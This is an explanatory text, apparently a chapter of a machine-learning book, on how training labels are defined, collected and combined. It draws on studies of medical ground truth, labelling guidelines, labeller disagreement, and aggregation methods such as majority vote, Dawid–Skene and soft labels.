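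Training a network to reproduce radiologists' grades could not settle this, because the network would learn to ignore whatever the grades leave out. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson, with Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two other colleagues, instead trained a network to predict the pain patients reported in each knee. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 other patients.

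In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were White. Among knees with the same radiologists' grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among knees with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the grade did.

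Reported pain doesn't measure only damage to the knee, since stress can make the same knee hurt more. But the network was given only the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of the pain that had some visible trace there. It could still have inferred a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients. The researchers checked for this and found that it predicted pain better than the standard grade even within racial groups. The cost algorithm had no similar protection, because its inputs included past spending, which brought patients' unequal access to care directly into the predictions.

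The choice of patients in the training set also mattered. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, while networks trained on mixed sets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The result supports the view that some of the unexplained pain comes from the knee, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the researchers could not tell which features the network was using. The network's scores explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Using them to judge severity would have doubled the proportion of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether surgery would have helped those patients.

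### When a hospital checks the labels

Hospitals that buy AI tools seldom see the labels behind them. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five tools. All five had impressive published results, but none met the managers' expectations in practice.

*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a tool that classified single mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign. Its makers had tested it against radiologists and announced that it beat every one of them. When managers asked where the correct answers came from, they learned that the answers were the opinions of a panel of radiologists who had looked at the same single mammograms. The makers considered the comparison fair because the people and the program had the same information.

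The comparison was fair as a contest, but it didn't show how well the tool detected cancer. A panel can miss a tumour that a single image doesn't show, and a program that also misses it is marked correct. The scoring can also favour the program. If the label is the panel's majority opinion, a program that always predicts that opinion scores 100%, while an outvoted radiologist is marked wrong even if a biopsy would later prove them right.

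In the clinic, radiologists would not diagnose cancer this way. They check their judgements against biopsy results where these exist. Otherwise they compare several kinds of image, follow changes over repeated visits, examine the patient, and consider age and family history. Lebovitz and colleagues call this process the experts' "know-how", as opposed to "know-what", the verdict alone, as recorded in a dataset. The managers decided to work with the hospital's own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

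The makers had practical reasons for using a panel. Most patients never have a biopsy, and waiting years to see who develops cancer is expensive. Doctors order biopsies when they already suspect something, so a dataset limited to patients with biopsies would contain few of the healthy scans that make up most of a clinic's work. For some tasks, such as drawing the edge of a brain tumour, experts don't agree on a standard for judging the answer.

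Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask how experts in the field check their own decisions, and to compare that standard with the source of the tool's labels. They think labels can be more objective for some tasks, such as rating a storm's damage by the insurance claims and government payouts that follow it. These sums are easy to verify, but they can have the same weakness as medical bills. A storm that flattens a street of uninsured houses produces few claims, and government payouts may not make up the difference. An insurer deciding how much to set aside could use the claims as they are, but a relief agency that used them to decide where to send help would tend to overlook that street.

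## How instructions to labellers shape the labels

With supervised learning, a team doesn't have to write rules for finding a cat among pixels, but it still has to tell its labellers what to count as a cat. It does this in written instructions called labelling guidelines. Labellers can already recognise a cat, so the guidelines need to cover only the doubtful cases, with rules such as "If another animal is in view, answer not-cat".

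Guidelines are also the main way a project's purpose gets into its data. A labeller who has never heard of the cat flap can still label pictures correctly for it if somebody has turned its purpose into a rule about other animals. In the category list for AudioSet, Google's collection of sound clips, the "Cat" entry is limited to sounds of the "familiar, furry, domestic carnivorous mammal", which excludes a lion's roar. The list also has an entry for "Hiss" under "Cat", but its definition covers both a cat giving a warning and an audience showing disapproval, so collecting everything under "Cat" would bring in some sounds made by people.

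### When the requester's own concept changes

The person who requests the labels may not have a settled concept to write down. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes, which can make their labels inconsistent. Someone might accept a cat poster as a cat at picture 40, see a dozen more posters, and start rejecting them at picture 90, which leaves picture 40 mislabelled by their new standard.

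To find out how common this is, the researchers asked nine machine-learning experts to label the same 200 web pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that each expert's two sets of labels matched on 81.7% of the pages on average, which leaves about 37 pages with different labels. For six of the nine, the change was statistically significant on a test of symmetry, which checks whether the changes went mostly in one direction. Careless slips should go both ways about equally often, so they could explain 37 changes if 19 went from "yes" to "no" and 18 from "no" to "yes". With a split of 30 to 7, the person has probably changed where they draw the line between "yes" and "no".

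Nine people is a small sample, but they were specialists who had every reason to know that inconsistent labels damage a model. Such inconsistency also makes test scores harder to interpret. A model that reproduced an expert's first set of labels perfectly would score only about 82% against the expert's second set, and a team that saw the score might spend weeks trying to improve the model. Few teams would notice that the expert's inconsistency caused the low score, since hardly any ask labellers to repeat their own work.

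An ordinary labelling tool makes the problem worse because it offers only two piles. A labeller who hesitates over a cat poster must pick one, and the tool records neither the hesitation nor the reason for the choice. Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, in which people can make named groups inside each pile. Amershi demonstrates it on the cat or not-cat task. Clear cases go into "definitely cat" and "definitely not cat", while other pictures go into groups with names such as "Cat Poster" and "Lions". If the labeller later decides that lions don't count, they can move the whole group to the other pile instead of searching for every lion they have labelled. They can also merge or split groups, and an assisted version of the tool recommends groups for new items.

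In the experiments, people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more than people using the ordinary tool. They also labelled more consistently and preferred the new tool. The extra revisions are a good sign, because people revise to bring their early labels into line with what they decided later. Labellers still have to decide which group the lions belong in, but if their choice is wrong for the project, the mistake is in one named group, where a colleague can find it.

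### Letting labellers find the doubtful cases

Many projects send their pictures to workers on a crowdsourcing site, who can't ask the requester about doubtful cases. The requester therefore has to foresee these cases and cover them in the guidelines. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue that this is often too much work, even for concepts that seem simple. They add that the usual ways of improving quality, such as screening workers and detecting poor work, don't help when the guidelines have gaps. For example, if the guidelines don't cover cartoons, a worker who labels a cartoon cat "cat" may have honest work rejected because other workers guessed differently.

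Their system, Revolt, needs no detailed guidelines and uses the workers' disagreements to find the gaps. It has three stages:

1. **Vote.** Several workers label each picture. If they all agree, the picture keeps that label.
2. **Explain.** If they disagree, each worker gives a short reason, such as "it's only a drawing" or "a leopard is a kind of cat".
3. **Categorise.** The workers read one another's reasons and sort the disputed pictures into groups, such as leopards and cartoon cats.

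The requester then chooses a label for each group. For the pet-photo search, the requester would label both groups "not-cat". For the illustration sorter, the requester would accept the cartoon cats and, if the library files leopards separately as it does lions, reject the leopards. Both projects could use the same groups, so the requester can decide what counts as a cat after seeing the data and change that decision later without paying for new labels.

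In experiments comparing it with ordinary crowdsourced labelling, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines but cost more. Versions in which workers collaborated were more accurate and cheaper than those in which they didn't. The higher price is easiest to justify when a requester expects to reuse the groups or change the boundary. A team that has already decided how to label leopards can save money by putting that decision in its guidelines.

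Revolt also depends on workers disagreeing. They would all label an ordinary tabby "cat", so tabbies would never reach the later stages. That label is wrong for the zoo escape alarm, and every house cat in the dataset would get it. When workers agree on a word's ordinary meaning but the project needs a different one, somebody still has to tell them which meaning to use.

### One view or many

Disagreement between labellers isn't always a fault. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels for questions on which people reasonably differ, such as whether a post is hateful. Descriptive labelling asks labellers for their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. Prescriptive labelling asks them all to apply the single view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what different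 people find hateful needs descriptive labels, whereas a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

Röttger and colleagues don't consider either kind better, but they think every project should choose one. Otherwise its labels will neither record the range of opinion nor consistently follow one policy. Their example is a hate-speech dataset whose labellers received 11 detailed criteria, some of which called for a personal opinion, such as whether a hashtag was "problematic".

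In an experiment to show how much the instructions matter, 60 people in the UK were recruited through a crowdsourcing site and divided at random into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
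| Prescriptive | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Say whether it meets the criteria, using a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but people will often agree by chance if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 80% of all the labels are the same. Two labels picked at random will then match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

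κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The published figures imply that chance agreement in the descriptive group was about 0.674, so kappa was (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20. With the detailed guidelines, kappa was nearly 0.8.

The control group matters most for anyone writing instructions. Its members were given a definition and asked for objective judgements, yet they agreed with one another no more than the people who gave their personal opinions did. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Labellers given a short definition apparently still relied on their own views, so a requester who sends out a dictionary definition of "cat" may unintentionally collect opinions instead of objective judgements.

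Röttger and colleagues designed the experiment to produce disagreement. They chose only posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, and they put ten men and ten women in each group because they expected men and women to disagree more. The low figures therefore don't measure how much people disagree about ordinary posts. The same choices also make the 0.78 more impressive.

High agreement among labellers doesn't show that the guidelines are right. If the cat-flap company told its labellers to answer "cat" for any furry animal with pointed ears, they would agree almost perfectly, but a flap trained on their labels would open for foxes.

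This affects how a project should use the customary thresholds. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) describes 0.6 as acceptable, though it generally recommends a minimum of 0.8, and advises teams to revise the guidelines and label again until agreement is satisfactory, which usually takes two rounds. That is a sensible way to find out whether a prescriptive guideline is clear enough for the whole dataset. In a descriptive project, a low kappa may be exactly what the researchers wanted to discover, or it may come from careless work, and the number alone can't distinguish them. (A model can also learn from the disagreement itself.)

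People have to read a guideline and compare it with the project's purpose to judge whether it is right. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage of prescriptive labelling, because people can challenge a written rule in a way they cannot challenge a labeller's private habits. But the rule has to be public. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that a whistleblower passed to the press in 2021. Somebody also has to choose which view the guidelines will contain, and may ignore the people the posts are about. No guideline covers every case, so labellers' own views still influence how they label the cases it leaves out. Earlier research found racial bias in hate-speech labels, and instructions written to counter the bias reduced it but did not remove it.

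### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Labellers given effectively the same rule can still give different labels if the question changes. This could undermine the plan of recording neutral facts first and applying each project's rule to them later. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that approach in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using four invented rules. An item breaks a rule if it has any one of that rule's three features.

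| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and the like; threats; obscene language |

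Each setting had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each one in each condition. In the factual condition, labellers said whether each of the three features was present. They never saw the rule, and the researchers applied it to their answers afterwards. In the judgement condition, different labellers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. As a matter of logic, the results should have been the same. (Balagopalan and colleagues call these conditions "descriptive" and "normative". Their "descriptive" covers any question about facts, so it includes both of the kinds of labelling that Röttger and colleagues contrast.)

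The factual condition produced more violations in all four settings. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. On individual items, the two sets of labellers differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals on which labellers in the factual condition disagreed with each other, the figure was 63%.

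Some of the gap might come from combining three answers. If a labeller has a 10% chance of saying "yes" to each of three doubtful features, independently, the chance of at least one "yes" is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Someone who judges the item as a whole might not combine small doubts in this way. But for 11 of the 12 individual features, people in the judgement condition were also less likely to say that the feature was present. For example, people who had to decide whether a dog could live in the building were less likely to call it large than people who only had to describe it.

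A lack of context doesn't explain the gap either. In a third condition, labellers answered the factual questions but were also told the context, for example that the clothes should be ones that "could be worn in an office or school setting". Violations in this condition still differed significantly from those in the judgement condition. For meals and dogs, the added context didn't significantly change the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. Telling labellers the context is therefore no substitute for asking them the question the system will have to answer.

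Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that labellers give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because wrongly finding one could harm the dog's owner, while wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes the dog. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold formula gives 0.75 instead of the usual 0.5. Someone who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then say that it is large but that it doesn't break the rule.

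This explanation fits the direction of the gap and the finding that close calls tended to go in favour of the person or dog. It remains an interpretation, because the researchers did not measure how bad the labellers thought each mistake would be. They did test some alternatives on part of the data. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking about the features before the verdict made a significant difference.

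Models trained on the labels showed the same gap. The team trained standard image and text networks on each set of labels and tested them all against people's direct judgements. The networks trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50% to 95% of it. In the comment setting, better labels appeared to help more than a bigger model. Training a small language model on direct judgements instead of factual labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, whereas keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%, though results in that setting varied a lot from run to run.

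These comparisons treat the direct judgements as correct because the system is supposed to reproduce human decisions. A school that wanted to enforce its sugar rule strictly could reasonably prefer the factual labels, but it should decide how strict to be and set the threshold to match. A school that trains on factual labels without knowing that they differ from direct judgements gets a harsher system because of the wording of the labelling question.

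The gap may also be smaller in ordinary data. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, and the answers affected no real tenant or pupil. Recording facts first is still a reasonable plan for the cat projects, because most of the facts proposed for them, such as whether an animal is a house cat or a lion, are clearer than "large" or "aggressive". An exception is whether a shape in the bushes is a second animal. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses such a model test it on direct judgements from the setting where it will run, and that dataset makers publish the exact questions they asked.

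### Revising definitions during a project

Teams discover many of the gaps in their guidelines only by using them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues describe relabelling the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to compare image classifiers. They trained seven labellers and stayed in constant contact with them. The team had expected earlier studies of ImageNet's faults to let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but new doubtful cases kept forcing them to revise the guidelines.

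At first the team told labellers to mark every object they could find. Some objects filled only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each labeller looked. The team changed the instruction to cover only objects that people notice when they first see the picture. Labellers also kept asking whether a toy gun was a gun and whether a face in a mirror was a face. The team responded by adding tags. A drawing of a tabby now has the label "tabby cat" and the tag "rendition", so each user of the dataset can decide whether drawings count.

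Some of ImageNet's definitions had never matched the pictures. The class "tiger cat" contained striped house cats, tigers and oncillas, which are small wild cats from Central and South America. Before labelling a class, the labellers looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition in a shared table. If a class had a misleading name, the team preferred to change the name and keep the pictures. That suits a benchmark whose users want to compare new results with old ones. A cat-flap company should keep the name and remove the pictures of tigers, because its definition has to come from what the flap is for.

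Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class. With the new labels, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, the highest-scoring model tested, stayed at about 91.4%. The gap between them shrank from almost 19 points to less than 14, although neither model had changed. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, since a model now gets credit for naming any labelled object in a picture.

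The shared table kept the labellers consistent, but a mistaken definition would affect every picture of that class. The team sometimes gave several labellers the same pictures without telling them, and compared the results to look for gaps. A "not sure" button let labellers put off a decision until the guidelines covered it. Labels from the early months followed instructions that had since changed, so the team began a second pass over the pictures with the finished guidelines.

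Discussing a disagreement can settle the disputed case without making the guideline clearer, and *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a way to check for this. Its labellers, who had training in policy analysis, compared pairs of policy directives but used different thresholds for calling a pair related. The team wrote a training guide with 90 worked pairs, each showing both labellers' original answers, the agreed answer and the reasons for it. It measured agreement on 30 other pairs before and after the training. If agreement improves on pairs that nobody has discussed, the labellers have learned a rule they can apply to new cases.

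Researchers who use language models as labellers also have to repair definitions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends changing one entry at a time to see the effect of each change. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreements between models to find unclear definitions, but allows only a human expert's answers to settle them.

In commercial projects, a guideline often passes through several companies, and its purpose can get lost. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study of people who work on perception systems, quotes one participant as saying of clients' guidelines, "we frequently revise them to improve efficiency". A change that saves time may also remove a distinction the client needed. The study lists poorly documented hand-offs between teams as a separate cause of inconsistent labels. *RE for AI in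 Practice* (2025), a study of labelling for self-driving cars, recommends version control for guidelines, which programmers already use for code. Teams can then trace each label to the version its labeller was following.

Some labels are mistakes that a team can correct without changing the definition. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes experts who checked claims in AI-written research reports. Working alone, they were right on 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. The researchers then had an AI fact checker challenge labels by submitting evidence, and the experts decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden set was 90.9%. Evidence could correct these labels because the literature either supports a claim or doesn't, but it isn't enough to decide how a lion should be labelled.

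### Relabelling after a definition changes

When a team changes a definition, some of its old labels become wrong even though the examples are the same. Relabelling everything is safe but expensive. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) proposes comparing the old and new rules to find which records the change could affect. If a bank lowers its threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 to 3,000, only the labels on payments between those amounts can change.

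The same reasoning also applies to rules with several conditions. Suppose the cat-flap company has 10,000 pictures and labels each one "cat" if it shows a living house cat and no other animal. Families with two cats complain that the flap stays shut when both arrive together, so the company changes the rule to "a living house cat and no animal of another kind".

| Pictures | Number | Old label | Under the new rule |
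|---|---|---|---|
| No living house cat | 6,000 | not-cat | not-cat |
| One house cat, no other animal | 3,700 | cat | cat |
| A house cat with another animal | 300 | not-cat | depends on the other animal |

The labels on the 6,000 pictures are still correct because those pictures fail a condition that the company didn't change, so changing the other condition can't affect them. The labels on the 3,700 are still correct because those pictures show no second animal, and both versions of the changed condition produce the same label in that case. Only 300 pictures need to be reviewed. A program can relabel them if the labellers recorded which animal accompanied the cat. If they recorded only that another animal was present, a person has to check the pictures.

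Lamaakal's system follows these steps automatically and sends a selection of the unclear cases to people. It then adjusts the existing model using the new labels and a sample of unaffected records, to preserve what was still correct. In tests on financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data, the system reprocessed 14.7% of the old records on average. An update took 179 seconds, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. The reprocessed records included 94.6% of those affected, so the system can leave a few outdated labels in place.

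Those datasets suit the method because their definitions are already explicit rules about recorded facts. Photographs have no such record unless the labellers make one, for instance by naming groups, as in structured labelling and Revolt. If the cat-flap company had kept only the labels "cat" and "not-cat", it could not tell its 300 doubtful pictures from the 6,000 with no house cat, and somebody would have to look through all 6,300 to find the doubtful ones.

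## What a model learns when labellers disagree

Many teams ask several people to label each picture and must then decide how to handle conflicting answers. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked up to 33 people whether a label such as "bird" or "canoe" fitted a photograph. For 38.5% of the 10,668 pairs of photograph and label, neither "yes" nor "no" got 66% of the answers. Contestants had submitted the pairs because they expected image classifiers to get them wrong, so ordinary photographs would cause less disagreement. But even for "bird", a very concrete category, more than half of the pairs (1,433 of 2,781) had no clear answer.

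### Four causes of conflicting labels

| Cause | Example | What would settle the label |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A tired labeller presses "cat" for a fox | Asking the same person again |
| Missing information | Only a tail shows above the sofa | A second photograph |
| An unclear category | Some labellers count lions as cats | A ruling from the team |
| A difference of view | Some people find a joke insulting and others don't | A decision about whose view counts |

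Parrish and colleagues found that labellers disagreed both when an image lacked the information they needed and when the limits of a category were unclear. One photograph showed people in white coats, with nothing to indicate whether they were physicians. Other images showed a painted bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. Everyone could see what these were, and the labellers disagreed only about whether to call them birds. Answers also varied with where the labellers lived. For one drawing, 92% of the American labellers accepted "bird", while 86% of the Indian labellers were unsure.

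A clearer definition can resolve disagreement caused by an unclear category, but it may not resolve a difference of view. Once the team rules that lions do not count as cats, labellers who read the ruling will agree about lions. People who share a definition of "insulting" can still disagree about whether a joke is insulting, because they bring different experience to it.

The labels alone often don't show why labellers disagree. Suppose 30% of the labels on lions are "cat". Every labeller might waver, answering "cat" 30% of the time, or 30% of labellers might always count lions as cats while the others never do. Either way, two labellers chosen at random will agree about a given lion with probability 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. The results differ only when one labeller sees the same lion twice. A labeller who wavers will repeat the first answer 58% of the time, while one with a settled reading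 will always repeat it.

Having the same person label an example more than once, which few projects do, can thus separate inconsistent choices from settled habits. It can't show whether a habit comes from a gap in the guidelines, a difference of values or ignorance, since a labeller who confuses herons with cranes will do so again next week. Written reasons help more, because "lions are felines" and "I thought it was a big tabby" need different fixes.

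Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model of this problem. In the model, each label depends on the answer the labeller believes is right (which may differ from the answer most people would give), how hard the item is for everybody, the labeller's stable tendencies, such as strictness, and momentary lapses. They tried the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four labellers had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same labellers judged all the answers and reasons without knowing whose they were.

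The researchers then estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in whether a judge accepted an answer. The variance was 1.16 for the judge, 0.94 for the item and 0.23 for the pairing of a particular judge with a particular labeller. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit this task better than a single shared truth. The estimates give that conclusion only modest support, because the items mattered almost as much as the judges, and a judge who rejects many answers may simply be strict. The sixteen pairings also include the four people judging their own earlier answers. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut, and that the causes are hard to separate with few labellers or few repeats.

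### What cross-entropy does with a split

In the worked training step near the start, a "cat" label moved the model's output up and a "not-cat" label moved it down. When labels on the same kind of picture conflict, these movements partly cancel, and the output settles where they balance.

Let q be the share of labels that are "cat", and let p be the model's output. The loss from that example, −log of the chance given to the label, is called cross-entropy. Averaged over the conflicting labels, it is

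L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of the loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. The best prediction p for an input is therefore q, the proportion of its labels that are positive.

Suppose seven of ten labellers take "cat" to mean a pet and three take it to mean any feline. If each labels an equal share of the lions, 30% of the labels on lions are "cat".

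| Output for a lion | Loss if everyone meant "pet" | Loss if everyone meant "any feline" | Average loss with the 7–3 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 3.23 |

The model learns to output 0.3 for a lion, which is wrong whichever meaning of the label is intended. Someone who means "pet" wants an answer near 0, and someone who means "any feline" wants an answer near 1. More lions labelled by the same ten people would only bring the output closer to 0.3.

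In the threshold formula, which weighs one kind of mistake against the other, p was the chance that a picture shows a cat. For a lion, 0.3 is instead the share of labellers who use "cat" broadly enough to include lions. The pet-photo search has a threshold of 0.2, so it would show the phone's owner every photo of a lion, although no owner wants them and nobody was unsure what the animals were. For a blurred shape, the same 0.3 could be a sensible estimate of the chance that the shape is the family cat.

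The result depends on the loss function. Squared error also gives 0.3, but average absolute error gives 0, because always predicting the more common label minimises it. The result also depends on the model treating all lions alike. A large network trained for long enough can memorise which lion got which label, and its outputs for new lions may then be erratic.

Taking a majority vote removes the 0.3. If all ten people label every lion, each lion becomes "not-cat" by seven votes to three, and the finished dataset shows no disagreement. That is right for the pet-photo search but wrong for the zoo escape alarm. With fewer votes per picture, the disagreement reappears as inconsistent labels that look like careless mistakes. If three labellers drawn from a large pool with the same 70–30 split vote on each lion, the majority will be "cat" for 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 of the lions, or about 22%.

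### When label noise is harmless

Random slips do less damage than a split reading. Suppose every labeller presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the picture shows. If careful labels would be "cat" with probability p, the labels with slips are "cat" with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This is above 0.5 exactly when p is above 0.5. An obvious tabby gets 0.9 instead of 1 and an obvious teapot gets 0.1 instead of 0, so the most likely answer doesn't change. This holds for any slip rate below 50%.

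The probabilities do change. The cat flap opens only when the output exceeds 0.9, and 0.1 + 0.8p can never exceed 0.9, so a flap trained on these labels would never open. The company could lower the threshold to 0.82, the output when the true probability is 0.9, but only if it knew the slip rate.

Errors in one direction move the boundary between "cat" and "not-cat". Suppose labellers never label anything else "cat" but miss 40% of the cats. A picture with probability p of showing a cat is then labelled "cat" with probability 0.6p, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.83. Every picture with p between 0.5 and 0.83 therefore switches from "cat" to "not-cat". If labellers miss more than half of the cats, "not-cat" becomes the more likely label for every picture.

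Errors that depend on the picture can be worse than random ones, even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose labellers miss 60% of black cats photographed at night and get everything else right. If such pictures make up a tenth of the dataset, only 6% of the labels are wrong, but the model will learn to keep black cats out at night.

So noise doesn't change which answer is most likely if errors are equally common in both directions and for every kind of picture, and if there are enough examples to average them out. Real errors seldom meet those conditions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets and found that most of the mislabelling was systematic. They give the example of a tiger, which is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

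The distinction between random and systematic errors also matters for tests. If 10% of the labels in a cat or not-cat test are random slips, a model with true accuracy *a* scores 0.1 + 0.8*a*. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% will score 86% and 82%, so they stay in the right order but the gap between them shrinks. When the errors are systematic, a model can gain marks by making the same errors as the labellers, so a less accurate model can outscore a more accurate one.

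### Methods for combining conflicting labels

Each common method treats the seven-to-three split on lions differently because it makes a different assumption about where disagreement comes from.

| Method | What the split on a lion becomes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Not-cat" | There is one right answer, and most labellers find it |
| Dawid–Skene model | "Not-cat", with three labellers marked as unreliable | There is one right answer, and labellers differ in how often they find it |
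| Soft label | 30% cat, 70% not-cat | The labellers are a fair sample of the people whose answers matter |
| One output per labeller | Seven answers of "not-cat" and three of "cat" | Each labeller is consistent and has labelled enough pictures |

Majority vote corrects most independent mistakes. If five labellers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But it can't correct mistakes that most labellers share. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) asked ecologists to check the 13,450 pictures of wild animals in ImageNet's validation set, and 12.3% had the wrong label. For the black-footed ferret, a rare nocturnal species, 98% of the labels were wrong. The original labellers were members of the public, and when most labellers can't tell one ferret species from another, they will outvote an expert who can.

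Rules other than a strict majority can give odder results. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a dataset of Reddit comments in which five people chose emotions for "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose admiration, one gratitude, one excitement and joy, one approval and relief, and one approval and desire. The dataset kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so its answer is "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A language model trained on such answers predicted them better than 87% of the labellers did. Kucharski points out that the model had at best learned to apply the researchers' rule for combining labels, which is a different skill from recognising emotions.

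Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a subtler method in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the labellers' reliability together:

1. Start with provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote.
2. Compare each labeller with those answers, to estimate how often they write "cat" for something else and how often they miss a cat.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to labellers with low error rates.
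4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and half the pictures show cats. The first labeller says "cat" and the other two say "not-cat". If the picture shows a cat, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. "Cat" is therefore four times as likely as "not-cat", even though most of the labellers said "not-cat".

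Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues used this method in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) to combine five workers' judgements on each proposed label, and got better results than with majority vote. But the method doesn't allow for two legitimate readings of a label. It would treat the three labellers who accept lions as writing "cat" too often, and would then give their "cat" less weight on a picture of a tail behind a sofa, where they may be as accurate as anyone.

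A soft label keeps the split between labellers by giving the model a target such as 30% cat and 70% not-cat. Under cross-entropy, the best prediction is the same as when training on the ten labels one by one. Estimating the share accurately takes many votes. If the true share is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with 11 votes and about 8 with 33. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) collected 11 votes on each object outlined in a photograph, and raised the number to 33 where a labeller had marked the object as impossible to decide. Exact ties were rare, at under 1% of objects, but in several classes the doubt came from the picture rather than from careless labelling.

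Models don't learn such doubt by themselves. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image models with people who had labelled the same pictures. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of the images, but people's labels for those images ranged from complete agreement to complete disagreement. Model uncertainty matched human disagreement better for pictures of facial expressions, where the training labels came from several people's votes. A model trained on one label per picture may correctly predict the most likely label without showing that people would disagree about it.

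A model can have a separate output for each labeller, predicting the label that person would give. The average of these predictions is a soft label. For a picture of a lion, three of the ten outputs would be near 1 and seven near 0, giving an average of about 0.3. A picture too dark to make out might have the same average, but with all ten outputs near 0.3. The separate outputs can therefore show whether the labellers firmly disagree or are all unsure.

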